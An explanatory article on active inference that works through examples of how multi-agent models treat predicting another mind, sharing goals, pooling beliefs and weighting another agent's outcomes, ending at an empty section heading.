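# Active inference accounts of empathy, shared goals and caring about others' free energy

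## What is active inference, and where can another agent enter it?

Active inference is a theory of perception and action developed in neuroscience, largely by Karl Friston at University College London. It treats an agent, whether an animal or a program, as having a probabilistic model of its surroundings. The agent revises its beliefs to fit what it senses, and acts so that what it senses will fit the model. Two related quantities, both with "free energy" in their names, measure how well it does this.

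Most early applications of active inference modelled one agent at a time. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) lists simulations of reading, eye movements, navigation and addiction, among other things. Several groups have since modelled two or more interacting agents, using the same mathematics to describe what it would mean for one agent to understand another, share a goal with it, or care how things go for it. Each proposal changes a particular part of the single-agent model, so this section explains that model first.

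### How badly the model fits

An agent's generative model is its probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world change and produce what it observes. In the finite versions that Da Costa and colleagues set out, the model consists of a few tables that give the probability of each state at the start, how each action moves the world from one state to the next, and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent has to infer the hidden states from its observations, as when it infers the temperature of a heat source from a sensation of warmth.

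Perception runs the model backwards, from observations to states. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer, but it calls for the total probability of the observation, summed over every state the world might be in, and for a realistic world that sum is out of reach. The agent therefore keeps an approximate belief $Q(s)$ about the state $s$ and adjusts it so as to lower the variational free energy:

$$F = E_Q[\ln Q(s) - \ln P(o,s)] = D_{KL}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s|o)] - \ln P(o)$$

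Here $o$ is the observation, $P(o,s)$ is the generative model and $E_Q$ is an average under the agent's belief. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when the two are the same. The last term, $-\ln P(o)$, is the surprise of the observation, which is large when the observation is improbable under the model. Since the divergence is never negative, $F$ is an upper bound on surprise.

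Suppose an agent wakes in a dark hut and cannot tell whether the stove is lit. It gives both possibilities probability 0.5. According to its model, it will feel warm with probability 0.8 if the stove is lit and 0.2 if not. It feels warm. The overall probability of feeling warm was 0.5, so the surprise is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69 nats (the nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, about 1.44 bits). If the agent leaves its belief at fifty-fifty, $F$ is 0.92 nats. If it moves to the correct belief, 0.8 for a lit stove, $F$ falls to its minimum of 0.69. Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling active inference*, conclude that an agent can find out how surprising its observations are by revising its beliefs, but has to act to get less surprising ones.

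### Scoring actions before taking them

Variational free energy concerns observations that have already arrived. To choose between courses of action, or policies, the agent needs a score for observations that it has not yet made. For each policy $\pi$ it uses the model to predict states, $Q(s|\pi)$, and outcomes, $Q(o|\pi)$. It then compares the predicted outcomes with its prior preferences, $P(o)$, the probability distribution over outcomes that encodes what it wants. The resulting score is the expected free energy, $G$, and lower is better:

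$$G(\pi) = D_{KL}[Q(o|\pi)\,\|\,P(o)] + E_{Q(s|\pi)}\big[H[P(o|s)]\big]$$

The first term, known as risk, measures how far predicted outcomes diverge from preferred ones. The second, ambiguity, measures how uncertain the observation would remain even if the agent knew the state, with uncertainty expressed as entropy, $H$. When ambiguity is high, observations are poor evidence about the world.

The same quantity has another common form:

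$$G(\pi) = -E_{Q(o|\pi)}[\ln P(o)] - I(s;o|\pi)$$

The first term is now the average degree to which the agent disprefers the policy's outcomes, and $I$ is the information that the agent expects the observation to give it about the hidden state. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) explains why the two forms agree. The expected information is the entropy of the predicted outcomes minus the ambiguity, and that entropy is part of the risk term. Risk therefore depends on the entropy of the predicted outcomes as well as on the agent's preferences, although its name suggests that only preferences matter.

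A more consequential variation is whether preferences are over hidden states or outcomes. The formulas above compute risk over outcomes, but Da Costa and colleagues compute it over hidden states, and *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) warns against assuming the two are interchangeable. In the hut, wanting the stove to be lit is a preference over hidden states, while wanting to feel warm is a preference over outcomes.

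In an example using the version over outcomes, the agent's prior preferences are 0.9 for feeling warm and 0.1 for feeling cold, and it must choose between two huts for the next night. Hut A has thick walls, so it is certain to be warm if the stove is lit and cold if it isn't. The agent thinks the stove is lit with probability 0.7. Hut B is so draughty that its warmth depends on the wind, and it is warm with probability 0.8 whether or not its stove is lit. The risk for hut A is $0.7\ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3\ln(0.3/0.1)$, or 0.15 nats. The risk for hut B is calculated the same way.

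| In nats, except the first row | Hut A | Hut B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of warmth | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Risk | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.50 |
| Expected free energy $G$ | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| The same $G$, as average cost minus expected information | 0.76 − 0.61 | 0.54 − 0 |

Hut A has the better score, even though it is more likely to be cold, because by spending a night there the agent will learn whether the stove is lit. It would learn nothing from a night in hut B. The formula subtracts the information even if the agent has no further use for it, perhaps because it is leaving the valley in the morning.

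Oddly, the agent would also prefer a one-in-ten chance of a cold night to guaranteed warmth. A hut that was certain to be warm would score 0.11, while a hut like A whose stove was lit with probability 0.9 would score zero, because its predicted outcomes would match the preferred distribution and leave no ambiguity. The agent is trying to match a distribution, so a modeller who wants something closer to plain maximising has to make the preferences much sharper, say 0.999 for warmth.

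### From scores to choices

Scores become choices through a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities:

$$Q(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\gamma G(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{-\gamma G(\pi')}}$$

The precision parameter $\gamma$ sets how strongly the scores affect the agent's choice. The two huts' scores differ by 0.39 nats, so the agent picks hut A with probability 0.50 at $\gamma = 0$, 0.60 at $\gamma = 1$, 0.83 at $\gamma = 4$ and 0.98 at $\gamma = 10$. Da Costa and colleagues report a biological interpretation in which the firing of dopamine neurons encodes $\gamma$ as a kind of confidence.

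Doubling $\gamma$ has the same effect on choice as doubling every difference in $G$. An observer who sees only which hut the agent picks therefore cannot distinguish a weak preference with high $\gamma$ from a strong preference with low $\gamma$. This ambiguity also affects attempts to infer an agent's concern for others from its behaviour.

### Why preferences take the form of expectations

$P(o)$ tends to confuse newcomers because it is a probability distribution over what the agent will observe, but it also represents what the agent wants. Tschantz and colleagues give the standard example of a body whose model makes a blood temperature of 37°C highly probable. In *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) add that a person is "surprised" to find their body at 35°C, meaning that the finding is both unexpected and unwelcome. Da Costa and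 colleagues call this an optimism bias in the agent's model.

Active inference treats wants as probabilities so that choosing an action becomes another inference problem and the agent needs no separate faculty for goals. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, describes how this is meant to work in a body. The brain predicts the bodily sensations of a movement, and reflexes make the prediction come true. *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (2015) observes that the framework blurs prediction and intention, as English does. For example, a parent who "expects" a child home by ten is both predicting and demanding it. If the child is late, the parent can close the gap between expectation and reality by changing the prediction or by fetching the child.

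The agent in front of the huts still has to keep two distributions over warmth separate, a forecast of 0.7 and a preference of 0.9. Many simulations specify the preferences separately from the predictive model. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, does not regard that separation as a deep feature of the theory, though he grants that in practice the preferences work much like a reward function. Exponentiating any table of utilities over a finite set of outcomes, then rescaling the results to sum to one, gives a preference distribution. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) maintains that reward here means something very different from reward in reinforcement learning, namely sensory states that the agent aims to visit often. For finite models like the huts, the difference seems to be mostly one of interpretation. Removing the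 information term from the second form of $G$ leaves ordinary expected utility, with $\ln P(o)$ as the utility.

### The principle and the recipe

Writers often confuse active inference with the free energy principle, which is a much broader claim. In *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, Friston (2019) presents the principle, partly tongue in cheek, as a theory of every "thing" that can be distinguished from its surroundings. The thing must persist for some time and have a Markov blanket, a set of boundary states through which all influence between inside and outside passes. A bacterium's cell membrane forms part of its Markov blanket. Friston argues that anything meeting these conditions can be described as having internal states that infer what lies outside and keep free energy low.

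Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, call the principle "(almost) tautological" and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which does not explain how to throw a ball. They say that committing to a specific generative model means committing to a specific theory that evidence could refute.

Active inference in the narrower sense is a method for building agents. *Toward Design of Synthetic Active Inference Agents by Mere Mortals* (2023) reduces the engineer's job to specifying a model and then continually minimising free energy in it while the agent interacts with its environment. Kenny separates the method further from the free energy principle. He uses standard techniques to derive perception and action in finite models from a single divergence, without appealing to the principle or to expected free energy.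 His criterion for action differs from one version of $G$ only by an entropy term. If he is right, an engineer can use the method without taking a position on whether the principle applies to living things such as bacteria.

If the free energy principle holds, it applies to everything that persists, including callous people, so it isn't enough to determine which agents care about which others. Only a particular generative model with particular preferences could do that, and whether even such a model defines care or merely renames it is open to dispute.

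### What psychologists mean by empathy

In psychology, "empathy" covers at least three things: working out what another person thinks or feels, coming to feel something similar, and wanting them to be better off. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, calls these theory of mind, empathy and compassion, and describes the last two as feeling with someone and feeling for them. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* reports broad agreement on a different list, whose third item is the regulation of one's own inner states and which does not mention concern.

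The argument for keeping the parts separate is that some people have one without another. Singer reviews evidence that theory of mind is impaired in autism but empathy is not, once researchers control for difficulty in identifying one's own emotions, and that psychopathy shows the reverse pattern. In her group's task, which measures both abilities in the same person, skill at one did not predict skill at the other. Sharing a feeling also doesn't reliably lead to concern. Singer notes that people often want to withdraw when the other's suffering becomes overwhelming.

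Depow, Francis and Inzlicht (2021), in *The Experience of Empathy in Everyday Life*, prompted 246 US adults seven times a day for a week and found that emotion sharing, perspective taking and compassion typically occurred in the same episode. The overlap may be somewhat inflated, because participants reported on themselves after being taught the definitions. The result is compatible with the finding that these parts of empathy can occur separately, since they need not often do so in healthy people. They may not occur together in an artificial agent, which has whichever parts its designers put in.

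### Three places for another agent

Return to the huts, and add a warden who looks after the stove in hut A.

The warden can enter as something to predict. Da Costa and colleagues mention, when explaining hidden states, that the heat source an agent senses might be another agent. Formally, nothing more is needed for the warden to enter this way. The agent's generative model acquires a theory of mind, a part that represents the warden's beliefs, goals or likely actions, and the 0.7 for a lit stove now comes from that part. If the warden has a similar model of the agent, each must predict what the other predicts. Murray-Smith and colleagues describe a user and a computer system as each other's environment in this way. Modelling the warden improves the agent's forecasts without changing its preferences, and a burglar could use the same model to learn when the warden is out.

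The two agents can also share a goal. Both represent "stove lit by dark" as the goal of a joint task, and each chooses its own actions to reach it, one fetching wood while the other lays the fire. *Interactive inference* (2022) extends the single-agent scheme to such cooperative joint actions. The partners need not wish each other well beyond the task.

The agent can also take the warden's outcomes into account when it evaluates its own actions. It estimates how an action would turn out by the warden's preferences, and adds that estimate to its own expected free energy with some weight. It might then leave the last of the wood for the warden and accept a colder night. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, make this weight an explicit parameter, λ, running from 0 to 1, and argue that earlier active-inference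 models of social interaction only predicted what the other agent would do. Giving the agent a prior preference for seeing the warden smile would be different, because that is a preference over the agent's own observations, and a photograph of the warden smiling might satisfy it.

These places only partly match the psychologists' parts of empathy. Prediction corresponds to inferring another's state, and the weight on another's outcomes corresponds to concern, but a shared goal matches none of the parts. Sharing a feeling has no obvious place in the formalism so far. Albarracin and colleagues explicitly leave it out, and their "empathy parameter" represents only concern.

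## Does predicting another mind amount to empathy?

An active-inference agent can predict the warden by modelling him as another active-inference agent. In this model, he has beliefs and preferences, scores his options by expected free energy and usually takes the option with the lowest score. To forecast his choice, the agent applies the same softmax it uses for its own choices to his scores, with a precision $\gamma_j$ that it attributes to him.

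The agent can also infer how the warden feels from what he does. Suppose it sees him put a log on the stove. In its model, adding a log scores 2 nats better than doing nothing if he is cold, and 1 nat worse if he is warm. With $\gamma_j = 1$, a cold warden adds the log with probability 0.88 and a warm one with probability 0.27. If the agent initially thought he was equally likely to be cold or warm, it now believes he is cold with probability 0.77, or 0.98 if it thinks he is more decisive ($\gamma_j = 4$).

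The agent can get its model of the warden in two ways. One is to reuse its own generative model with different parameters, which is called simulation. Albarracin and colleagues give each agent a model of its partner with the same states and observations as its own. The agent then infers how cooperative, reciprocating, precise and other-regarding the partner is. This is only partly a simulation, because a separate module makes the forecasts and the agent doesn't rerun its own planning. The other way is to keep a separate factor, or block of beliefs, for each other agent. Reuse spares the agent from learning a model from scratch, but an agent that never feels the cold may misread why the warden is at the stove. A separate factor can represent a very different mind if the agent has enough evidence to learn it.

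### Reading a body through one's own

*The role of interoceptive inference in theory of mind* (Ondobaka, Kilner and Friston, 2017) applies the idea of reuse to interoception, the sensing of internal bodily states such as temperature and heart rate. These states shape what people do, so knowing someone's bodily state narrows down the possible explanations for their behaviour. On this account, we infer their state by finding the one that would have made us act the same way.

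Ondobaka and colleagues give the example of seeing a woman shiver. The same high-level expectations in the observer's model predict both the feeling of cold and the sight of shivering, so "she is cold" is a good explanation for what the observer sees. The observer then predicts that she will want to go back indoors, based on what the observer does when cold. Because the body tends to fulfil predictions about itself, an observer who simulated the cold too faithfully would start shivering as well. The researchers say that the observer has to turn down the bodily prediction errors that would otherwise cause imitation or open emotional contagion.

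They expect bodily states to be harder to read than movements. People can see their own arm reach for a cup and compare it with someone else's, but they can't see their own pupils dilate, so they have to learn what such cues mean from other people, probably while forming early attachments. Internal sensations are also imprecise in location and timing, so an observer might mistake a one-second blush on one side of a face for a change in the light.

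The paper is theoretical and includes no simulation. Ondobaka and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that people who are better at reporting their own internal states are also better at recognising emotions in faces. This fits the account but is only a correlation. They also suggest experiments with conflicting cues, such as a gentle touch from someone whose hair is standing on end. They expect observers to give more weight to movement because it is easier to read.

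The step from inference to sympathy is much less secure. Ondobaka and colleagues write that seeing a woman shiver may induce contagion and empathy, and they take this to imply that the observer can sympathise with her wish to get warm. But the observer can believe she is cold without preferring that she be warm, and contagion would only add an unpleasant feeling, which the observer could relieve by looking away.

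### Cooperating without a model of the partner

Strategic games let researchers observe what agents do with their predictions. *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Demekas, Heins and Klein, 2023) studies pairs of agents that do not model each other's minds. In each round, the two agents simultaneously cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. These payoffs are the agents' log preferences. Each agent tracks the joint outcome of the previous round and learns which outcomes tend to follow its own moves.

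Two identical agents that always take the better-scoring action begin by defecting, because each initially thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. As both keep defecting, each comes to think it less likely that it will get the payoff of 4 for defecting while the other cooperates, and eventually they both cooperate in the same round. They then switch between cooperating and defecting for a while, because they haven't yet learned what happens if they defect after mutual cooperation. Once they learn that this also leads to mutual defection, they cooperate from then on. With a higher learning rate, the same sequence happens sooner.

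The two agents first switch to cooperation because their scoring favours uncertain outcomes, not because they expect a higher payoff. At that point, cooperating appears to offer an even chance of 3 or 1, for an average of 2, while defecting offers 2 with near certainty and a small chance of 4. An agent that simply maximised its expected payoff in the next round would keep defecting. These agents' score consists entirely of risk, which favours higher entropy in the predicted outcomes, and the even chance contributes 0.69 nats. With these payoffs, cooperation scores better than defection once the probability the agent assigns to getting 4 by defecting falls below about 0.14.

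The result also depends on the agents being alike. If one learns faster, it cooperates first and gets a payoff of 1, while its partner gets 4 and has more reason to defect. Some mismatched pairs still reach cooperation, but others never cooperate in the same round and remain in mutual defection. Adding randomness to the agents' choices lets more combinations of learning rates reach cooperation.

Demekas and colleagues then switched off learning in a trained agent and paired it with a partner that moved at random. The agent had learned the Pavlov strategy, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. It would therefore defect again after defecting against a partner that had cooperated.

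### One factor for each player

*Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2025) gives its agents a small model of the other players. Each agent has a separate factor for each player, representing how inclined that player is to cooperate. The agents don't know one another's payoffs. Each agent combines its forecasts of the other players and scores each of its own actions by its own payoffs plus what it expects to learn.

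Groups of two or three agents played 500 rounds of Chicken, in which a player does best by defecting while everyone else gives way and worst by defecting alongside another defector. They then played Stag Hunt, in which cooperating earns the highest payoff if enough players do it and the lowest if too few do. Each condition had 50 runs. The researchers compared different games and group sizes but didn't test agents without the opponent model, so we can't tell from the experiment how much that model helps.

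In three-player Chicken, one agent always ended up defecting while the other two cooperated. Although each agent acted to lower its own expected free energy, the group's total rose because two of the three had settled for the worse action.

In Stag Hunt, all three players cooperated in every run when a successful hunt required only two of them but, somewhat paradoxically, settled on defection in every run when it required all three. Playing the easier version first led groups to cooperate in the harder one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues attribute this to trust, which in their model is a forecast, carried over from the earlier game, that the others will cooperate.

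### Planning around another agent's beliefs

*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a fuller model of another mind. The agent keeps one set of beliefs about its own position and the world, and a second about the other agent's position and beliefs about the world. The two sets can differ, so the agent can represent the other as ignorant or mistaken.

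To plan, the agent first works out what the other is likely to do, given the other's beliefs and goals. It adjusts its own picture of the world to allow for that move, evaluates its own options, and then imagines what each of them would observe. It repeats the process for later time steps. The adjustment uses a message like those that agents in belief-sharing schemes send one another, except that here it passes between two parts of the same agent's model. For a single step, averaging over the other's likely actions, the score is:

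$$G_i(a_i) = E_{Q(a_j)}\Big[E\big[-\ln P_i(o_i)\big] - I(s_i;o_i)\Big]$$

Here $i$ is the planning agent, $j$ is the other agent, $P_i$ is the planner's own preference distribution, and $I$ is again the expected information. The other agent's preferences affect the score only through the forecast $Q(a_j)$.

Pitliya and colleagues compared pairs of agents on a 3×3 grid. In some pairs one agent had theory of mind, and in others neither did. In one task, the agents had to swap corners, and the shortest route for both went through the centre, where a collision would leave them permanently stuck. The agents without theory of mind collided and neither reached its goal, but when one agent had theory of mind, it predicted the other's route and went around.

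In the other task, both agents knew of an apple in the bottom-right corner that only one of them could eat. More apples could appear elsewhere in the top and bottom rows, with probability 0.25 per time step. The agent without theory of mind and its partner both headed for the known apple with probability 1.0, so only one of them ate. The agent with theory of mind explored towards the bottom-left corner with probability 0.95. It found another apple, and both agents ate.

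These are illustrative runs on a tiny grid. Pitliya and colleagues left statistical comparison across random seeds to future work, and they gave the agent the other's goals instead of making it infer them. The runs do show how a model of another mind can keep agents from getting in each other's way.

The simulations don't show one agent doing anything for the other's sake. A collision would have left the predicting agent stuck too, and it gave up the known apple because it expected the other agent to get there first. That expectation is odd, since the agents started at equal distances and a random draw decided ties. It may be a side effect of planning the other's move first. With a clear head start, the same agent should take the apple, because its score doesn't include the other's hunger.

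### Would a good predictor come to care?

There is a more indirect argument that prediction leads to concern. Other people are a major source of surprise, and an agent that minimises free energy has reason to make its surroundings more predictable. Someone who is frightened, hungry or exhausted may behave erratically, and an agent that modelled them well enough to see the connection would have a reason to help. For example, it should give the better bed to someone who forgets the stove after sleeping badly.

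That is a reason to help, but the agent could get the same benefit without helping. An agent that gives the stove a 0.7 probability of being lit has 0.61 nats of uncertainty about it. Looking after the warden might bring this close to zero. Threatening him, locking him in beside the stove, or moving to a hut that has no warden might do the same. If these all remove the uncertainty equally well, the agent's choice depends on the drawbacks each has for the agent. And if the warden's misery is entirely predictable, relieving it would not reduce the agent's uncertainty.

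A predictable partner can also be easier to exploit. With the payoffs that Demekas and colleagues used, an agent that is certain its partner will cooperate expects no surprise from the partner's move whatever it does itself, but it gets 4 for defecting and only 3 for cooperating. It therefore defects with probability 0.73 at $\gamma = 1$ and 0.98 at $\gamma = 4$. The lone defector in three-player Chicken benefits from a similar situation. In a direct test, Albarracin and colleagues found that predicting an opponent did not produce cooperation when the agent gave no weight to the opponent's outcomes.

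An agent that plans far enough ahead will sometimes treat its partner well because a mistreated partner could leave or retaliate. A defender of the argument could cite this, but the good treatment depends on the partner's ability to leave or retaliate, and concern matters most when the partner can do neither.

The premise that agents favour predictable partners may not always hold either. Minimising expected free energy favours learning, so an agent may seek out a partner it doesn't yet understand and lose interest once it does.

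### What interaction adds

Second-person neuroscience studies people while they interact, and its proponents object to treating social understanding as one person observing another. *An Active-Inference Approach to Second-Person Neuroscience* (Lehmann, Bolis and colleagues, 2023) describes live interaction as two agents continually changing what the other has to predict. For example, someone curious about the time may hesitate to look at their watch because their colleague might think they want to end the conversation. The colleague makes the same kind of nested inferences.

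The coupling extends to the body. People breathe in before taking their turn to speak, and Lehmann and colleagues cite evidence that interacting pairs have more stable and more closely shared heart-rate dynamics than non-interacting pairs. They also note that people can reduce the prediction error between them by making themselves easier to predict. On this view, two people in a live exchange predict each other partly by working together, so an agent that only watches and exploits is a poor model of the process.

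There is evidence that interacting with someone differs from observing them. Lehmann and colleagues describe a study in which people looked less at a stranger sitting opposite them than at the same stranger on a screen. In simulations of very simple agents, neural activity was more complex when the agents interacted with each other than when they faced "ghosts", whose movements did not respond to them. It was also more complex than an isolated agent could have produced, which Lehmann and colleagues take to suggest that each agent had become part of a larger system.

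*Enactive-Dynamic Social Cognition and Active Inference* argues that if agents are coupled to their surroundings, little about those surroundings is hidden from them, so theories that start by assuming other minds are completely hidden are mistaken. *Two-Person Neuroscience and Naturalistic Social Communication* reports a claim by Schilbach and colleagues that interactions create new shared intentions and motivations. If so, an experimenter who examines only one agent's model of the other could miss the point at which concern arises.

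This is a reasonable objection to drawing conclusions about human relationships from agents that only forecast each other's moves, but it doesn't establish that coupling produces concern. For example, boxers respond to each other continuously, and a swindler benefits from seeming predictable. Lehmann and colleagues draw some of their evidence for nested inference from strategic games in which people had to anticipate an opponent. Their proposed experiments would measure responses such as confidence in one's actions and heart-rate variability with an erratic partner, but not helping. A more direct test would measure whether closely synchronised pairs give up more to spare each other a loss, even when either person could easily walk away.

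## How do active-inference agents come to share a goal?

Two agents that model each other face a regress, because each has to predict what the other predicts. Friston and Frith (2015), in *A Duet for one*, avoid the regress by giving both agents the same model. Each agent treats the sensations it causes and the sensations the other causes as coming from one process, so neither needs a separate model of its partner.

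The agents are simulated songbirds. Each bird's generative model has two layers of chaotic dynamics: a slow layer that shapes the song as a whole and a fast layer that produces the chirps. The birds take turns, each singing for two seconds while the other listens. A singing bird has to lower the precision it assigns to what it hears, because its own voice reaches it slightly late and the resulting prediction errors would disrupt the song.

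The birds started from random states, and their songs diverged when they were out of earshot. When they could hear each other, they synchronised almost immediately, because the listener inferred the state behind the singer's song and could then carry on from where the singer stopped.

Friston and Frith say that this worked only because both birds had the same model. Having the same model is closer to sharing a goal than it may seem, because predicting a movement brings it about, so two birds that expect the same song are both about to sing it. But the birds have no other song to choose, and the experimenters fixed the schedule of turns. Lundh's (2026) review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* describes a version in which turn-taking needs no schedule. A bird that expects a song and hears silence can remove the error by singing, and it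 doesn't need to sing while another bird is singing.

A companion paper by Friston and Frith (2015), *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics*, drops the assumption that the models match from the start. One bird started with a value of 1 for the parameter that sets how strongly the slow layer drives the fast one. The other started at 0.5, so its song was simpler. Both birds updated this parameter after each one-second exchange. Over 32 exchanges, the values converged and the birds began to synchronise. When the birds couldn't hear each other, they had only silence to learn from, and both had lost their song by about the 16th exchange.

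Learning to predict each other explains why the birds' models converge, but not why they converge on anything in particular, since two silent birds would also predict each other perfectly.

### Shared protentions

*Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people share a goal when common experience has led them to anticipate the immediate future in the same way. The paper draws on the philosopher Edmund Husserl's idea of "protention", the implicit anticipation of what is just about to happen. Someone listening to a familiar tune, for example, hears each note as leading to the next without deliberately predicting it. The paper associates protentions with the background knowledge in a generative model's parameters, and distinguishes them from the explicit forecasts that the model produces.

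The formal version has two parts. The first is a polynomial functor, which describes an agent's boundary by listing the configurations the agent can adopt and the inputs it can receive in each:

$$p = \sum_{i \in p(1)} y^{p[i]}$$

Here $p(1)$ is the set of configurations, $p[i]$ is the set of inputs available in configuration $i$, and $y$ is a placeholder. For example, having closed eyes is a configuration with no visual inputs. To describe a group, the researchers place its members' boundaries side by side and give each agent a model of the whole arrangement. Each agent then predicts its own actions, the other agents' actions, and how the environment will respond to them all.

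Nothing so far requires these models to agree. The second part is a sheaf, a mathematical structure that combines local pieces of data into a whole if the pieces match wherever they overlap. Suppose the agent from the huts models the woodpile and the stove, while the warden models the stove and the chimney. If both models have the stove lit by dark, they match on the overlap and "glue" into one model of the hut. If the warden's model has the stove cold, they don't glue, which means the agents disagree. Agents whose models glue inhabit what Albarracin and colleagues call a shared universe and, given suitable models, share protentions.

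The paper contains only mathematics, with no simulation or new data, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't yet provide a specific testable model. Gluing is also different from sharing a goal. Two chess players can agree about the board, the rules and the likely winner while wanting different winners. To share a goal, they would also need matching prior preferences. The difference is easy to miss because active inference expresses both forecasts and wants as expectations.

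### Pooling what each agent sees

Agents that already share a model can use it to combine their evidence. *Federated inference and belief sharing* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2024) simulates three sentinels sitting back to back, each able to see about a third of the horizon. Someone is standing nearby or circling them. The sentinels can't see motion directly, and can tell friend from foe only at close range. Each continually broadcasts her beliefs about where the visitor is, how close they are and whether they are friendly, along with how confident she is in those beliefs.

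A sentinel combines the broadcasts with her own evidence by adding log probabilities:

$$\ln Q_n(s) = \ln Q_n^{\text{own}}(s) + \sum_{m \neq n} \ln Q_m(s) + \text{constant}$$

$Q_n^{\text{own}}$ is what sentinel $n$ would believe without hearing the others, and each $Q_m$ is another sentinel's broadcast belief. A confident sentinel has more influence on the result than an uncertain one.

The visitor started in front of the first sentinel and walked clockwise for eight time steps. When the sentinels could communicate, the third sentinel had located the visitor by step three, two steps before it entered her view. Without communication, she formed a precise belief only at step five. Communication generally lowered the sentinels' free energy, but at one step it slightly raised the free energy of the first sentinel, who had seen the visitor for herself. Friston and colleagues suggest that the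 other two had distracted her. In further simulations, a naive agent learned the sentinels' language by listening to them, and three naive agents developed a language of their own.

The sentinels share beliefs but have no joint task. Each turns her head to reduce her own uncertainty. She informs the others only because the simulation makes her broadcast constantly, without penalty, and she can't choose to keep quiet or to lie.

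Adding up beliefs in this way also has a flaw. A broadcast belief includes what the sender thought before looking, and Friston and colleagues note that the receiver inherits this prior along with the evidence. If the receiver had the same prior, it now counts twice. Suppose the agent and the warden both think, with probability 0.6, that the missing matches are in hut A rather than hut B. Neither goes to look, but each adds the other's belief to its own, and the probability rises to 0.69. It rises to 0.84 after a second exchange and 0.96 after a third.

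In *Belief sharing*, Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024) show this happening among agents searching a network of locations for an object. Two agents began with a slight belief that the object was at location 11 or 13. The researchers restricted the agents' movement so that neither could gather evidence about it, but the agents grew steadily more confident by exchanging beliefs. In another simulation, four agents started convinced that the object was at location 1. Each eventually visited location 1 and didn't see the object there, but none could rule the location out, because the others' beliefs outweighed its own observation. Çatal and colleagues call the first pattern an echo chamber and the second self-doubt.

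Their remedy is for each agent to broadcast only what its latest observation implies about the object's location, leaving out its prior. In the example of the matches, neither party has looked, so neither has anything to send, and both stay at 0.6. This change removed both failures in the simulations. It still treats the other agents' observations as independent evidence, so if the same shadow misled two agents, the error would presumably be counted twice.

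Sharing full beliefs seems to do harm only in particular circumstances. The two failures occurred when agents started with the same unsupported or mistaken belief. Çatal and colleagues also tested every combination of starting positions and object locations, five times each. Agents that shared full beliefs found the object about as often as those that shared only evidence, and both groups did better than agents that didn't communicate.

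Self-reinforcing agreement is a defect when agents are looking for matches, but it may be useful when they have to settle on an arbitrary goal. For example, if two agents only need to press the same button, they don't need a good reason to choose the red one.

### Showing a partner the goal

In *Interactive inference*, two agents move through a maze with 21 locations and have to finish at the same button, red or blue. They start at opposite ends of a central corridor, and the buttons are on either side of its midpoint.

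Each agent's model has hidden variables for its own position, the other's position and the joint goal. There are 21 possible positions for each agent and four possible joint goals (both press red, both press blue, or either of the two mismatches), which makes 1,764 combinations. An agent assumes that its partner moves efficiently, so it considers red a more likely goal as the partner gets closer to red. It plans moves for both of them but can carry out only its own.

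In the first simulation, neither agent knew the colour, so each gave probability 0.5 to "both red" and 0.5 to "both blue". Across 100 runs, the agents' beliefs at first diverged as they considered different colours, but quickly aligned. After that, the pairs almost always succeeded. The colour they settled on was random. When the researchers stopped the agents from inferring the goal from each other's positions, the agents' success rate fell drastically and they kept switching between colours, even though they still found out at the end of each trial whether they had succeeded.

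In the second simulation, one agent knew the colour. If the colour was red, the two models differed as follows.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Initial belief about the joint goal | 0.5 both press red; 0.5 leader presses red and follower blue | 0.5 both press red; 0.5 both press blue |
| Outcome that counts as success | Both at the red button | Both at the same button |
| What the agent is unsure about | What the follower will do | Which colour is right |

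The leader can get to red in three moves through the corridor, but the first two would be the same if it were going to blue. The route around the edge takes five moves, but from the first step it only makes sense if the leader is going to red. People doing joint tasks often exaggerate or reroute their movements in this way to make their intentions easier to read, which researchers call sensorimotor communication.

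The leader takes the longer route because of the information term in expected free energy. It already knows the colour, so its initial 0.69 nats of uncertainty about the joint goal are entirely about the follower's part. In the model, positions near one button and far from the other give clearer evidence about the joint goal, and expected free energy favours actions that produce such evidence. The follower interprets positions in the same way, so it can infer where to go from a route that the leader scores as informative. The leader has no separate representation of the follower's beliefs. The researchers treat the entropy of the leader's joint-goal variable as its estimate of how uncertain the follower is.

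A simplified calculation shows why the leader later stops taking the detour. Suppose the extra moves carry a penalty of 0.3 nats, and the detour would remove all uncertainty about the joint goal while the corridor would remove none. If the leader thinks the follower has a 0.5 chance of going to red, the detour provides 0.69 nats of information, which outweighs the penalty. If the chance is already 0.95, the detour provides only 0.20 nats, and the corridor scores better.

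The simulated leaders followed this pattern. Across 100 runs, they were very likely to choose the long route in the first five trials, and from about the tenth trial they were more likely to choose the corridor. In a 30-trial example, the pair failed in the first two trials and succeeded in all the rest. When the researchers removed the information term from the score, leaders took the long route significantly less often and the pairs' success rate rose more slowly. In an earlier experiment with people in the same kind of maze, leaders were likely to take the short route only when the follower's estimated uncertainty was very low.

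### Does the group have a goal of its own?

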